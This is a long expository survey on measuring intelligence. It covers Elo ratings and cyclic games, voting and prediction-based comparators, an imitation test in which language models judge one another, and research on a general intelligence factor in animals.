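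Ratings fail more badly when results form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. A 70 per cent score corresponds to a gap of 147 points, so A should be 147 points above B, and B 147 above C. This would put A 294 points above C and give A an expected score of 84 per cent, but A wins only 30 per cent of those games. The best-fitting ratings are equal, because each player wins half of its games overall. They predict 50 per cent for every pair, even though one player in each pair wins 70 per cent of the time.

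However, a cycle doesn't show that the players have no relevant properties of their own. Rock beats scissors because of what rock and scissors are each like. Bertrand and colleagues use a model that gives each player two numbers, *u* and *v*, instead of one. The natural logarithm of A's odds of beating B is then:

(*u* of A × *v* of B) − (*v* of A × *u* of B)

If A's numbers are 0.99 and 0, B's are −0.49 and 0.86, and C's are −0.49 and −0.86, the model correctly predicts a win rate of about 70 per cent in all three matchups. Each pair of numbers describes one player, and together they predict every result. A single number for each player couldn't show who is better, because the results form a cycle.

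### Transitive and cyclic parts

Most games fall between these extremes. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that a large class of two-player games can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The games have to be zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, meaning that both players are in the same position. (Chess qualifies if each pair plays once with each colour.)

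To find the transitive part, we rate each player by its average margin against everyone in the group, counting a margin of zero against itself. Suppose that A beats B by an average of 4 points, B beats C by 4, and A beats C by 2. The ratings are then 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. The cyclic part is whatever the ratings leave unexplained:

| | Actual margin | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
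| A against B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B against C | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C against A | −2 | −4 | 2 |

Agent A does 2 points better against B than expected from their ratings, B does 2 points better than expected against C, and C does 2 points better than expected against A. Each agent's gain against one opponent cancels its loss against the other, so these differences have no effect on its rating.

When a game has a cyclic part, the ratings also depend on who else is in the group. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves have the same average result. Balduzzi and colleagues add a second copy of scissors, so rock beats two opponents and loses to one. Its average goes up and paper's goes down. In a purely transitive game, a new opponent would shift everyone's average by the same amount, leaving the gaps unchanged. The more cyclic the game, the more a rating describes the agent's place in a population rather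 than the agent itself.

### What real games are like

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied nine games that people play, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of these games, they created about 1,000 programs by running standard search methods at different strengths, including some designed to lose. They then recorded which programs beat which.

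All nine games had a strong transitive part. Cycles were most common among middling players and became rarer towards the top and bottom, so a graph with skill on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling on the horizontal looks like a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 real game records from xiangqi, or Chinese chess. This support is useful because the first result might have come from the way the researchers built their programs.

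Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each strategy in their construction encodes an identifying number in its early moves, reads the opponent's number, and then plays to win or lose according to a fixed table. Nobody plays Go like this, so we can learn little about real players from the proof.

However, the transitivity of popular games is partly a selection effect, since it depends on what people like to play. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people enjoy games in which practice leads to improvement, and point out that people almost never use rock-paper-scissors on its own to measure strategic skill. In Colonel Blotto, a game popular with theorists, players divide a fixed budget between several areas, and whoever spends more on an area wins it. Cycling in this game kept increasing with skill. Contests that nobody designed for fun, such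 as wars, could therefore be more cyclic than popular games.

Data on human players show that a single skill number is useful but incomplete. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, examined eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Scrabble and people's votes between chatbots. In all eight, they rejected the hypothesis that each player has one fixed skill number. But systems with a single skill number still made the most accurate predictions in seven of the eight, beating systems designed to represent cycles. The more complicated systems must estimate more about each player and usually have too little data to do so. Tennis players, for example, had about 50 matches each. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 competitors, with more than 4,000 games each.

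In most of these datasets, most pairs of players had never played each other. A rating earned against some opponents therefore helps predict results against others, as we would expect if players carry an ability from one contest to the next.

An agent's rank in one game doesn't always carry over to others. Gemini 3 Pro came first in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' chess contests but eighth of ten in their poker contests. The poker ranking also depended on the measure. Grok 4 won the third most chips per hand, but it won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents, because much of its winnings came from weak players. The researchers also had models play Werewolf, in which most players try to work out through discussion which of them are secretly werewolves. The full set of 31,472 games showed no cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But random samples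 of 1,000 of those games contained about two cycles on average, so some apparent cycles are noise.

### Equal results despite unequal ability

Two agents can be evenly matched in a contest without being equally intelligent, so intelligence can't simply be an advantage over another agent. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. A player who tosses the coin instead of choosing doesn't have to think at all, but will win half the time against any opponent, however intelligent. Similarly, a child who has learned to play noughts and crosses properly can draw with any computer.

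A defender of the relational view can reply that we need more opponents. Suppose a careless player shows heads 60 per cent of the time. The strategist notices and wins 60 per cent of their games, while the coin-tosser still wins 50, so the results now show the difference in ability. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a similar case in rock-paper-scissors, where two groups of players can be evenly matched although one is better at exploiting an opponent who always plays rock.

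This is a good reply, but it gives up the idea that two agents' relative intelligence is the advantage one has over the other. The coin-tosser is level with both the strategist and the careless player, yet the strategist has an advantage over the careless player. Elo ratings fitted to these three players would put the coin-tosser in the middle and predict that the strategist would win 53 per cent of games against it, which is impossible in the long run. If we bring in other opponents or games, we have to decide which to include and how much each should count, as Legg and Hutter had to with environments. An imitation contest might expose differences better, but we would still be choosing which contest to use.

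### Forklifts and starting positions

The opposite problem is an advantage that doesn't come from ability. In Windows on Theory's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares himself with Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. He is much weaker than she is, but would be stronger with a forklift. He argues that if we measure strength by what someone can do, it makes sense to treat it as a property of a system rather than an individual.

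He thinks the same may be true of intelligence. A GPT model, which is trained mainly to continue text, could provide most of the intelligence that a person or another AI system uses to pursue its goals, without having goals of its own. This is awkward for the claim that intelligence is a differential between wills. On that view, a model with no goals has no will and therefore no intelligence. Yet if only one of two evenly matched rivals had access to the model, that could decide who won.

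A defender could consistently say that the contest is between two systems, each made up of a person and their tools, but often we want to know how much the person contributed. To find out, we could have the rivals swap tools and compete again. Game Arena similarly swaps starting positions. Each pair of models played 20 games of chess with each colour, and in poker they played every sequence of deals twice, with the seats and cards swapped. This cancels out the advantage of moving first and some of the luck, though poker still involves so much luck that each pair played 20,000 hands. Outside games, swapping is often impossible, as with a business rivalry, which can't be rerun with the two founders' fortunes exchanged.

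Another approach judges the moves as well as the result, since someone can play very well from a bad position and still lose. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, gives chess players a score that rises with their results and falls with the size of their mistakes, as judged by a chess program. The score uses the same scale as IQ. Among world champions, Magnus Carlsen came first with 161. Viswanathan Anand scored 159, although his mistakes were slightly smaller. Ismail's explanation is that Carlsen's style drew more mistakes from his opponents.

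Even this score therefore depends partly on the other player. The judge is also a chess player with its own limits. In Ismail's data, the "mistakes" of the best chess programs added up to a negative total because those programs were better than the ones judging them.

### Power and shared goals

Contests with a winner are only one kind of interaction. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos starts with a project team whose members may want different things from the project. He defines an agent's power as the best result it could expect by choosing its own actions, given what everyone else is doing, averaged over the goals it might have.

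In a game where the players' results always add up to the same constant, their total power is at least that constant. The two are equal only if every player is already responding to the others as well as possible, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The total can be higher when two beginners play chess, for example. Only one can win, but both have the power to win, because each makes blunders that the other could exploit. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, their results add up to 0 but their powers can add up to 2. As one player improves, her own power stays the same and her opponent's falls.

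One commenter thought this was fairly obvious because better play by one side leaves less for the other. Alex Turner, who supervised the work, replied that he had at first expected total power to equal the constant even when people played badly.

Power in this sense doesn't measure intelligence, because a beginner has the power to win if a winning line of play exists, whether or not he can find it. The gap between a player's power and actual result is more informative, because it shows how much the player missed. In these games, the players' gaps add up to the amount by which total power exceeds the constant. But each gap depends on the opponent, since a better opponent leaves fewer opportunities for the player to miss.

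When agents want the same thing, neither has an advantage over the other to measure. Two engineers designing a bridge together both succeed or both fail, yet one may be far better at the job. Stavrianos suspects that if everyone's goals are identical, everyone has as much power as in the best case. This seems too optimistic, because two colleagues with the same goals may both be using an inferior file format if neither would gain by switching alone.

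We can still compare teammates by replacing one with another. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used their Werewolf results to calculate how a team's chance of winning changed when one model replaced another. Substituting Gemini 3 Pro helped in every role, whichever model it replaced. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped depended on the role and the model it replaced. Werewolf teams oppose each other, but the same method would work for the engineers, who have no opponents. The method supports the relational view to the extent that it measures a difference, but that difference is between two candidates for the same place on a team, whose wills need not conflict.

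### How other agents change what an ability is worth

In *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, Wakeling and Bak (2001) use simulated competitors to make a broader case for the relational view. In each round of their game, 251 agents independently choose one of two groups, and those in the smaller group win. Each agent is a small neural network whose input is the winning group in each of the last few rounds. When an agent loses, it weakens the connections that led to its choice.

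In one simulation, 250 agents could remember two rounds and one could remember three. The agent with the longer memory won 99.8 per cent of the time. The others reacted to the same information in much the same way, so they kept crowding into the same group, and the agent with the longer memory had just enough extra information to predict them.

Its success depended on being unusual. Wakeling and Bak showed that when all the agents have the same length of memory, each time a situation recurs, the agents who won last time repeat their choice and the losers choose at random. About half of the losers stay where they were and become the new minority. If a share *x* won last time, (1 − *x*)/2 will win this time, and the share of winners settles at one third. So an agent that remembers three rounds would win only about a third of the time against 250 others like it, which is worse than tossing a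 coin. In a population with memories spread evenly from one round to eight, agents with longer memories did better, but none of them won even half the time.

A longer memory doesn't guarantee success, even when only one agent has it. An agent that remembered eight rounds could not do better than coin-tossing when it played against 250 agents that remembered four. Eight rounds can produce 256 different histories, and each agent had only 48 neurons in its middle layer, too few to learn a response to each history. When Wakeling and Bak gave all the agents more of these neurons, an agent that remembered five rounds could do well against 250 that remembered four.

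They conclude that nobody can tell whether an agent will succeed without knowing about its competitors, and that its success can't be separated from its intelligence. One objection they raise to their own view is that a measure of intelligence could be based on facts about an agent that we can compare objectively, such as its memory and number of neurons. They reply that every existing measure of intelligence, including IQ, really measures success in some context. They think it is impossible to say whether Albert Einstein or the polar explorer Ernest Shackleton was more intelligent, because each succeeded in his own way of life.

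The reply shows that we have to specify a task, but not that we have to specify rivals. Shackleton's ability to survive in the Antarctic didn't depend on how well other explorers could do it. Wakeling and Bak's simulations do support the more limited claim that the value of an ability can depend on how many others have it. The agent with a three-round memory has the same network whether it wins 99.8 per cent of the time or a third of the time, much as Shoemaker's key keeps its shape when someone changes the lock. How far this applies to intelligence in general depends on how much of what intelligent agents do resembles the minority game. Wakeling and Bak mention a case that doesn't resemble it, the athlete who comes last in the Olympic 100 metres final but can still outrun almost everyone in the world. That athlete's speed can be measured with nobody else on the track.

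## Comparing two agents without scoring either

A comparator is a rule for deciding which of two agents is more intelligent without giving either a score, as a balance compares two stones. A good comparator would avoid some of the problems with scores: universal intelligence needs a weight for every environment, and Elo ratings can change when new players join the pool. But to rank more than two agents, a comparator must also be transitive, which is difficult to achieve.

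### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats environments as voters. He uses a version of Legg and Hutter's set-up, in which agents collect rewards from environments, without chance. Each environment votes for whichever agent earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. An agent gets one vote whether it earns 10,000 more than its rival or 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except for rewards 10,000 times as large.

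The simplest election would have only one voter, but Alexander proves that no single environment is enough. Put any agent in the environment and write down its actions. Then build a second agent that repeats those actions in order, whatever it observes. It will get the same responses as the first agent and earn the same total. If one environment decided the matter, every agent would be exactly as intelligent as some agent that ignores everything around it. (The proof needs environments without chance. A recording of a good poker player's bets would do badly once someone reshuffled the cards.)

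With several environments, the obvious rule is to go with the majority. But suppose three agents earn these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Environment 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Environment 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so majority voting produces a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule doesn't help much. He considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent group ranking and that meet two conditions. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the group ranking must too. The group's order for any two candidates must also depend only on how the voters order those two. With finitely many voters, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which the group always follows one particular voter. Here the dictator would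 be a single environment, and a recording can do well in a single environment.

There may be a loophole, because Arrow assumed that a voter's choices in one election are independent of its choices in another, whereas an environment's votes on different pairs of agents are linked. Alexander mentions this but expects it would be hard to exploit.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover infinitely many voters, and here the voters are environments, of which there are infinitely many. The economists Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that the rules meeting Arrow's demands then correspond to mathematical objects called ultrafilters. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain an ultrafilter as a decision about which sets of voters count as a majority. The empty set is never a majority. Adding voters to a majority leaves it a majority. If a set isn't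 a majority, then the voters outside it are. If two sets are majorities, the voters in both also form a majority.

Transitivity requires this last condition, even though ordinary elections violate it. With three voters, the first and second form a majority, and so do the second and third, but the second voter alone does not. If one majority puts A ahead of B and another puts B ahead of C, the only voters certain to put A ahead of C are those in both majorities. With finitely many voters, taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a single voter, the dictator, but with infinitely many, the majorities can keep shrinking without ever reaching one voter. Mathematicians call an ultrafilter of this kind free.

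A free ultrafilter gives a transitive ranking of all possible agents without a dictator, but no finite set of environments counts as a majority. An agent could beat its rival in each of the first trillion environments on the list and still rank below it, so no finite test would be evidence about the ranking. Alexander objects that universal intelligence depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although nearly all environments are more complex. His own comparators have the opposite fault if each environment appears on the list only once, because the simple ones then have no effect on the result.

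Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that no one can give an explicit example. Suppose the environments are numbered. An ultrafilter must count either the even-numbered ones or the odd-numbered ones as a majority, and nothing we know about intelligence gives us a reason to prefer either choice. If one agent always does better in the even-numbered environments and another in the odd-numbered ones, this choice alone determines which agent ranks higher. A complete ultrafilter requires infinitely many such choices.

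These choices also produce odd rankings for versatile agents. Suppose the first observation reveals whether an environment is even- or odd-numbered, and a third agent uses it to copy whichever of the other two is better there. The third agent does as well as the better specialist in every environment, yet one of Alexander's theorems implies that it ranks exactly level with one of the specialists. If the even-numbered environments are a majority, its skill in the odd-numbered ones does not raise its rank. Alexander concedes that his comparators are a "rather monolithic approximation" of real-world intelligence.

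He also accepts that two ultrafilters can rank the same agents in opposite orders. He sees this as an advantage, since they might measure different types of intelligence, but it means that voting doesn't give a neutral ranking. Voting replaces Legg and Hutter's weights with the choice of an ultrafilter, which is just as arbitrary and which nobody can spell out. All free ultrafilters agree only when the result is the same in all but finitely many environments. That never happens for two agents whose differences affect their rewards because, as Leike and Hutter showed, each agent does better than the other in some environment, and that environment has infinitely many variations.

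Nor do these elections make intelligence a relation between agents. Each vote compares two rewards that the agents earned separately.

### Predicting the other agent

A more relational rule puts A ahead of B if A can predict B but B can't predict A. The blog post *more on predicting agents* illustrates this with agents whose behaviour follows a polynomial. Suppose an agent's moves are the square numbers: 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A predictor that can represent only straight lines sees 1 and 4 and expects 7, then sees 4 and 9 and expects 14, so its guesses are always 2 too low. A predictor that can represent squares will be right every time after the first three moves, and could also predict an agent that moved in a straight line. The rule therefore puts the agent with the richer set of models ahead.

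This rule is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what either agent wants, which is often hard to find out. But a commenter on the post objected that nothing could then be smarter than a true random number generator, which isn't intelligent at all. The generator wouldn't be smarter than anyone either, because it can't predict anyone. It would be level with both a mathematician and a moth, even though the mathematician can predict the moth.

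Being predictable can also be a sign of competence. Another comment gives the example of a child who says 2 + 2 is "green". Adults are much easier to predict on this question because they have learned the right answer. And an agent can predict another's strategy without recognising that it is better. Suppose Alice favours teamwork, Bob favours independence, and both know this. Each can predict the other, so the rule treats them as equal, but one may have a much better strategy.

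In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved limits on how good predictors can be. His predictors are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. They have unlimited time, and count as having learned a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes. No predictor can learn every sequence that computers can generate, because for any predictor, a second program can run it and output the opposite of each guess. The predictor sees each digit before guessing the next one, but is wrong every time. The second program is just the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so it is hardly more complex than the predictor.

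This is awkward for the prediction rule, which ranks the reversing program higher because the program works out each guess in advance and the predictor never gets a digit right. The same trick works against any predictor, so the ranking has no top. The winner also needs only a copy of the loser, not greater ability, and might do badly against every other agent.

Legg also proved that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. A very simple program can still learn some complex sequences. For example, if a million random digits come before an endless run of zeros, a program that always guesses 0 is always right once the zeros begin. Beyond some level of complexity, which Legg put at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of reference machine and formal system, programs that can learn every sequence up to that level exist,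 but nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them. So even if prediction were the right test of intelligence, mathematicians couldn't certify the best predictors.

The sequences that cause this trouble take an extremely long time to compute. Legg showed that one fairly simple predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit, for large enough *n*, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. Hibbard points out in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) that for *n* above 400, this limit exceeds an estimate of all the operations the universe has ever performed. The predictor could therefore learn any sequence that our universe could generate, but it would take far too long to run.

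Hibbard then made prediction a contest by letting the program generating the sequence see the predictor's guesses and try to evade them, as in matching pennies. He proved that, for any limit on computing time, some predictor eventually predicts every evader within the limit, and some evader eventually escapes every predictor within it. Both work by simulating all possible opponents, so a side with a large enough advantage in computing power always wins. He also ran experiments with much simpler programs that gained memory when they won and lost it when they were beaten. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the memory and kept it, though more frequent random moves could prevent this.

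The contest may therefore measure computing power more than anything else we mean by intelligence. Randomness makes it unreliable even as a measure of computing power, because a player who tosses a coin still wins half the rounds, whereas an opponent with enough computing power can learn to predict a program's pseudo-random moves.

Hibbard later proposed grading agents by the most powerful class of opponents in which they could defeat every member. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) keeps his focus on how fast the defeated opponents' running times grow, but calls his method for measuring that growth somewhat arbitrary and surveys alternatives. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2012) raise a more serious problem in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*. If an excellent player were changed so that it deliberately lost to one very simple opponent, it would fall to the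 lowest class, despite playing as well as ever against everyone else. They say that, by similar reasoning, humans could end up there too.

They also describe three simple programs for matching pennies. The second beats the first, and the first beats the third, but the second only draws with the third. They conclude that it makes more sense to average an agent's results, which brings back the problem of weighting the opponents.

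### Imitating the other agent

In the standard Turing test, a human judge exchanges text with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Critics object that this measures how human a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, adds that an imitator may fool a judge because the imitator is good or because the judge is bad. He thinks machines should replace humans both as judges and as the ones being imitated.

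*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents, A and B, by having B question an unknown partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is A with instructions to imitate B. B then guesses which it is. If B is right no more than half the time, plus a small allowance, A ranks at least as high as B. If B also fails to pass as A when the roles are reversed, A ranks strictly higher.

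Mitropolsky explained the reasoning in an earlier blog post, *What is Intelligence? Or "Distinguishability is All You Need"* (2026). If B can't tell A from another B, A can do everything B can do, as far as B can judge. Similarly, cryptographers treat the numbers a program generates as random enough if no feasible test can distinguish them from truly random ones. He also argues that the test would improve if models learned about it in training, because they would become better at both imitating and judging. A fixed set of questions, by contrast, becomes useless as a test once models have seen the answers.

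The definition's weak point is the phrase "as far as B can judge". If B is an excellent mathematician but can only guess who its partner is, every agent ranks at least as high as B, including those that can't add. The post also claims that any two agents are comparable, but this doesn't follow from the definition, since neither may be able to pass as the other. The later paper more carefully describes a partial ordering, which allows for such pairs.

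### When imitation is transitive

The imitation rule may not be transitive. Mitropolsky and colleagues give two reasons why A might not be able to imitate C, even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C. A has to show one of B's abilities, such as imitating C, only if B asks to see it, and C might notice mistakes that B misses.

Their theorem closes these gaps with some strong assumptions. When B is the judge, it must sometimes ask its partner to imitate C, and then question the partner just as C would. A must also be at least as good at imitating C directly as at imitating B imitating C. In that case, C's advantage over guessing when it judges A is at most:

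(B's advantage when it judges A) / (how often B asks for an imitation of C) + three further terms

The other terms are C's advantage when it judges B, the difference between B's questioning and C's, and the chance that the assumption about A fails. Suppose B is right about A 51 per cent of the time, an advantage of 0.01, and asks for an imitation of C in one game out of ten. The first term is then 0.1. If the other three terms are 0.02 each, C could still be right about A 66 per cent of the time. If B asks in only one game out of a hundred, the first term is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that current language models meet these conditions.

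Transitivity is easier to prove if one fixed agent judges every comparison, but the results then depend on which agent is the judge. In a small trial with ten games for each combination, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge ranked the other models in a clear order, while DeepSeek V3.2 accepted most imitations and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected nearly all of them. Claude Opus ranked first of four models when DeepSeek was the judge and last when Qwen3 32B was.

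Another problem is that an agent can't imitate behavior it has never seen. If every copy of B knows a password and asks its partner for it, A will fail, however capable it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore also define a version in which A can question a copy of B before the game. A can then ask for the password and imitate B perfectly. This solves the simplest case, but they leave more sophisticated password tricks as an open question.

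### Nine models imitating one another

Mitropolsky and colleagues tried the test on nine language models that were prominent in April 2026, running 2,160 games. With no allowance above 50 per cent, when A ranked at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A ranked at least as high as C just under 60 per cent of the time. Some of these failures of transitivity are probably noise, since each comparison used only 50 to 80 games. A larger allowance makes the results more transitive, but if it is large enough, every model passes against every other.

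They therefore also gave each model a score, which is the average of how often it fooled the others and how often it was right as a judge. Like a chess rating, this score depends on the other models in the group. The last column of the table gives each model's rank on a leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Fooled others (%) | Right as judge (%) | Average (%) | Leaderboard rank |
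|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 81.0 | 76.9 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 74.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 55.0 | 72.9 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 70.8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5 | 56.8 | 65.6 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 57.1 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 49.5 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5 | 51.3 | 45.4 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0 | 51.0 | 44.5 | 9 |

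Although the test has no fixed questions, its order by average score differs from the leaderboard only in two swapped pairs of neighbouring models. It agrees less closely with Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Among the eight models that both rank, Grok is third in Arena but sixth in this test.

The separate columns fit less well. DeepSeek fooled the others more often than Gemini or Claude Opus did, and GPT-5.4 was the best imitator but a poor judge. It answered "different" to almost everyone, and recognised another copy of itself in only 7 of 39 games. GPT-5.4 was right 58 per cent of the time when Claude Opus was the imitator, and Claude Opus was right 49 per cent of the time when GPT-5.4 was the imitator. With no allowance, GPT-5.4 ranks strictly above Claude Opus, partly because it answered "different" so often.

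### Ability or familiarity

Mitropolsky and colleagues classified the judges' questions in the transcripts, including those from another 945 games in which the imitator could question its target beforehand. Of the 2,817 games with questions they could classify, 88.5 per cent included at least one about identity, style or similar signs of a particular model. Only 62.6 per cent included a substantive question, for example about mathematics, science or coding, and 7.2 per cent included substantive questions but none about identity or style. In one game, Claude Opus asked Gemini, which was imitating it, whether it was exaggerating its Claude-like manner. Gemini said it was, and Claude Opus decided that only a real Claude would be so reflective. Human judges in recent Turing tests were even less interested in substance, and only 3 per cent of their conversations involved logic or maths.

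Rewording the instructions made little difference, but telling judges to ignore style and identity and ask at least one substantive question sometimes made a large one. Claude Opus's detection rate fell from 96 to 28 per cent of games for Qwen's imitations, and from 55 to 4 per cent for Gemini's. When the instructions also asked for the hardest questions it could check, these rates rose to 60 and 20 per cent. Gemini's detection rate for Qwen's imitations fell from 100 to 88 per cent when it was told to ignore style and identity, and to 60 per cent when it was also asked for hard questions. Its rate for Claude Opus's imitations fell from 58 to 36 per cent, then rose to 44. Most of the other results changed little, and Claude Opus still detected Ministral, the weakest model, 96 per cent of the time.

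The most revealing result is that Claude Opus mistook Qwen for itself in most games when style cues were banned. Qwen is far below Claude Opus on the leaderboard, so the ban should have mattered little if the judges had been relying on differences in ability. The results for Ministral suggest that judges can detect a large enough gap in ability, but much of what the test measures seems to be familiarity with how a particular model talks. Mitropolsky and colleagues chose models from the same period that had been public for a while, so the models had probably already learned something about one another.

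Questioning another agent beforehand doesn't always make it easier to imitate. When Gemini could question Claude Opus first, its imitation became almost impossible to detect. But its imitation of Mistral Large got worse, and so did Ministral's imitation of Qwen. After reading ten transcripts from pairs where questioning had made the imitation worse, Mitropolsky and colleagues suggested that the imitators had exaggerated a few quirks. Learning to imitate another agent from a short conversation takes skill, and so does thinking of questions that would expose an impostor. More capable models may be better at both, which would explain why the average scores follow the leaderboard.

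So the average score may be a reasonable indicator of ability among these nine models, just as Spearman thought even ridiculous stunts could indicate *g*. Mitropolsky and colleagues say that agreement with leaderboards doesn't establish that the test measures general intelligence. Imitation works much less well as a definition of "more intelligent", because agents can differ in ways unrelated to ability. A zoologist who has studied chimpanzees for forty years couldn't pass as a chimpanzee among chimpanzees, nor could a chimpanzee pass as a zoologist, so the test would rank neither above the other.

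## The search for g within animal species

Spearman's calculation needs only a group of individuals who all attempt the same several tasks, so researchers can apply it to chimpanzees, mice or any other species whose members will do the tasks. A general factor found in a group of mice would describe how those mice differ from each other, not how mice compare with people.

The psychologist Christopher Chabris expected researchers to find a general factor almost everywhere. In 2007 he proposed a Law of General Intelligence, which Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues quote as "measurements of cognitive ability tend to correlate positively across individuals". He added that the first component should account for a substantial share of the variance if the tests and subjects are both diverse. He thought the law might extend to honeybees and fruit flies.

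### How an animal test battery works

Researchers usually test animals by hiding food and recording how they find it. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) tested wild Australian magpies on four tasks with cheese as the reward. In the first, a bird had to learn which of two lids, each a different shade, covered a well containing cheese. Its score was the number of trials it needed to choose correctly in 10 out of 12 consecutive trials. To test spatial memory, the researchers hid cheese in the same well each time, out of eight, then counted how many wells the bird searched one, two and three days later. In the third task, the birds chose between two strands of cheese and a pile of two to five. In the last, they watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells, then searched for it.

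Much of the work in designing these tests is ruling out other ways to succeed. The researchers rubbed cheese inside all the wells so that the birds couldn't find the right one by smell. They used two shades of one colour in case a bird had a favourite colour. At the end of the memory task, they turned the board around and left it empty to check that the birds were relying on remembered position rather than smell.

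### Hunger, boldness and bodies

These precautions make each task a better test of what it is meant to measure, but other factors, most obviously motivation, could still affect scores on all the tasks. Suppose that hunger correlates at 0.5 with the score on every task, and that the tasks have nothing else in common. Under the one-factor model, scores on any two tasks would then correlate at 0.25, and a factor analysis would find a general factor that reflects differences in hunger.

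Boldness can have the same effect, because a timid animal hesitates in front of any unfamiliar apparatus. Persistence matters too. *Cognitive tasks could be biased towards generalists* compared wild bee species that visit many kinds of flower with species that visit few. It found that the two groups learned equally well, but the specialists gave up on the task sooner. A researcher who counted only completed trials could mistake this for slower learning. An animal with poor eyesight or stiff joints will also do badly on many tasks, however good its memory is.

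Blackburn and colleagues checked for several of these problems. A magpie's weight, how much it foraged, how efficiently it foraged and how quickly it approached the apparatus did not predict its score on any task. This is reassuring, though none of these directly measures how much a bird wants cheese when it is tested.

Researchers also need to know whether an animal would get a similar score if they tested it again, because a score that depends mostly on luck can't correlate strongly with anything. If two tasks measured exactly the same ability, but only half of the variance in each was repeatable, their scores would correlate at just 0.5. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* gathered 44 studies of 25 species and distinguished between repeating the same task later and giving a different task meant to measure the same ability. The second is the harder test, because an animal could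 do consistently well at one task thanks to a habit that is useless in others. But repeatability doesn't rule out the other explanations, since boldness is often repeatable too.

### From mice to magpies

Mice provide the most evidence. Louis Matzel and his colleagues have given many groups of mice a battery of five learning tasks, according to Flaim and Blaisdell's *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024). Scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance. If those percentages are for a first principal component, the tasks' average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.29, close to the human average of 0.29 that Carroll found.

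Charles Locurto and his colleagues tested 60 mice and got a different result. They used six cognitive measures, along with measures of stress and activity, and found four components. One mainly reflected stress, and two cognitive measures loaded on each of the other three. Blackburn and colleagues point out that six measures are too few to identify three separate abilities with any confidence. But the result shows that even in the best-studied species, the general factor depends on which tests are used. Critics also suspect that most tasks in mouse test batteries rely on spatial ability.

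The primate results are mixed too. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave a broad set of 11 tasks to cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. All the tasks, including a social one, loaded positively on a single factor. In rhesus monkeys, the first component of scores on six tasks accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, but that figure comes from a study of cognitive decline in old age. If the older monkeys did worse on everything, age could have produced much of the correlation between tasks.

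Esther Herrmann and her colleagues found that chimpanzees' abilities fell into two clusters, one for tracking and finding rewards and another that combined quantities, causes and communication. Young children's abilities fell into three clusters. Blackburn and colleagues cite this study as evidence for separate abilities, along with one by Amici and colleagues (2012) that used data on individuals from seven primate species. But clusters don't rule out a general factor, because human abilities also form clusters within a hierarchy with *g* at the top. In a different sample, of 99 chimpanzees, the first factor accounted for 19 per cent of the variance.

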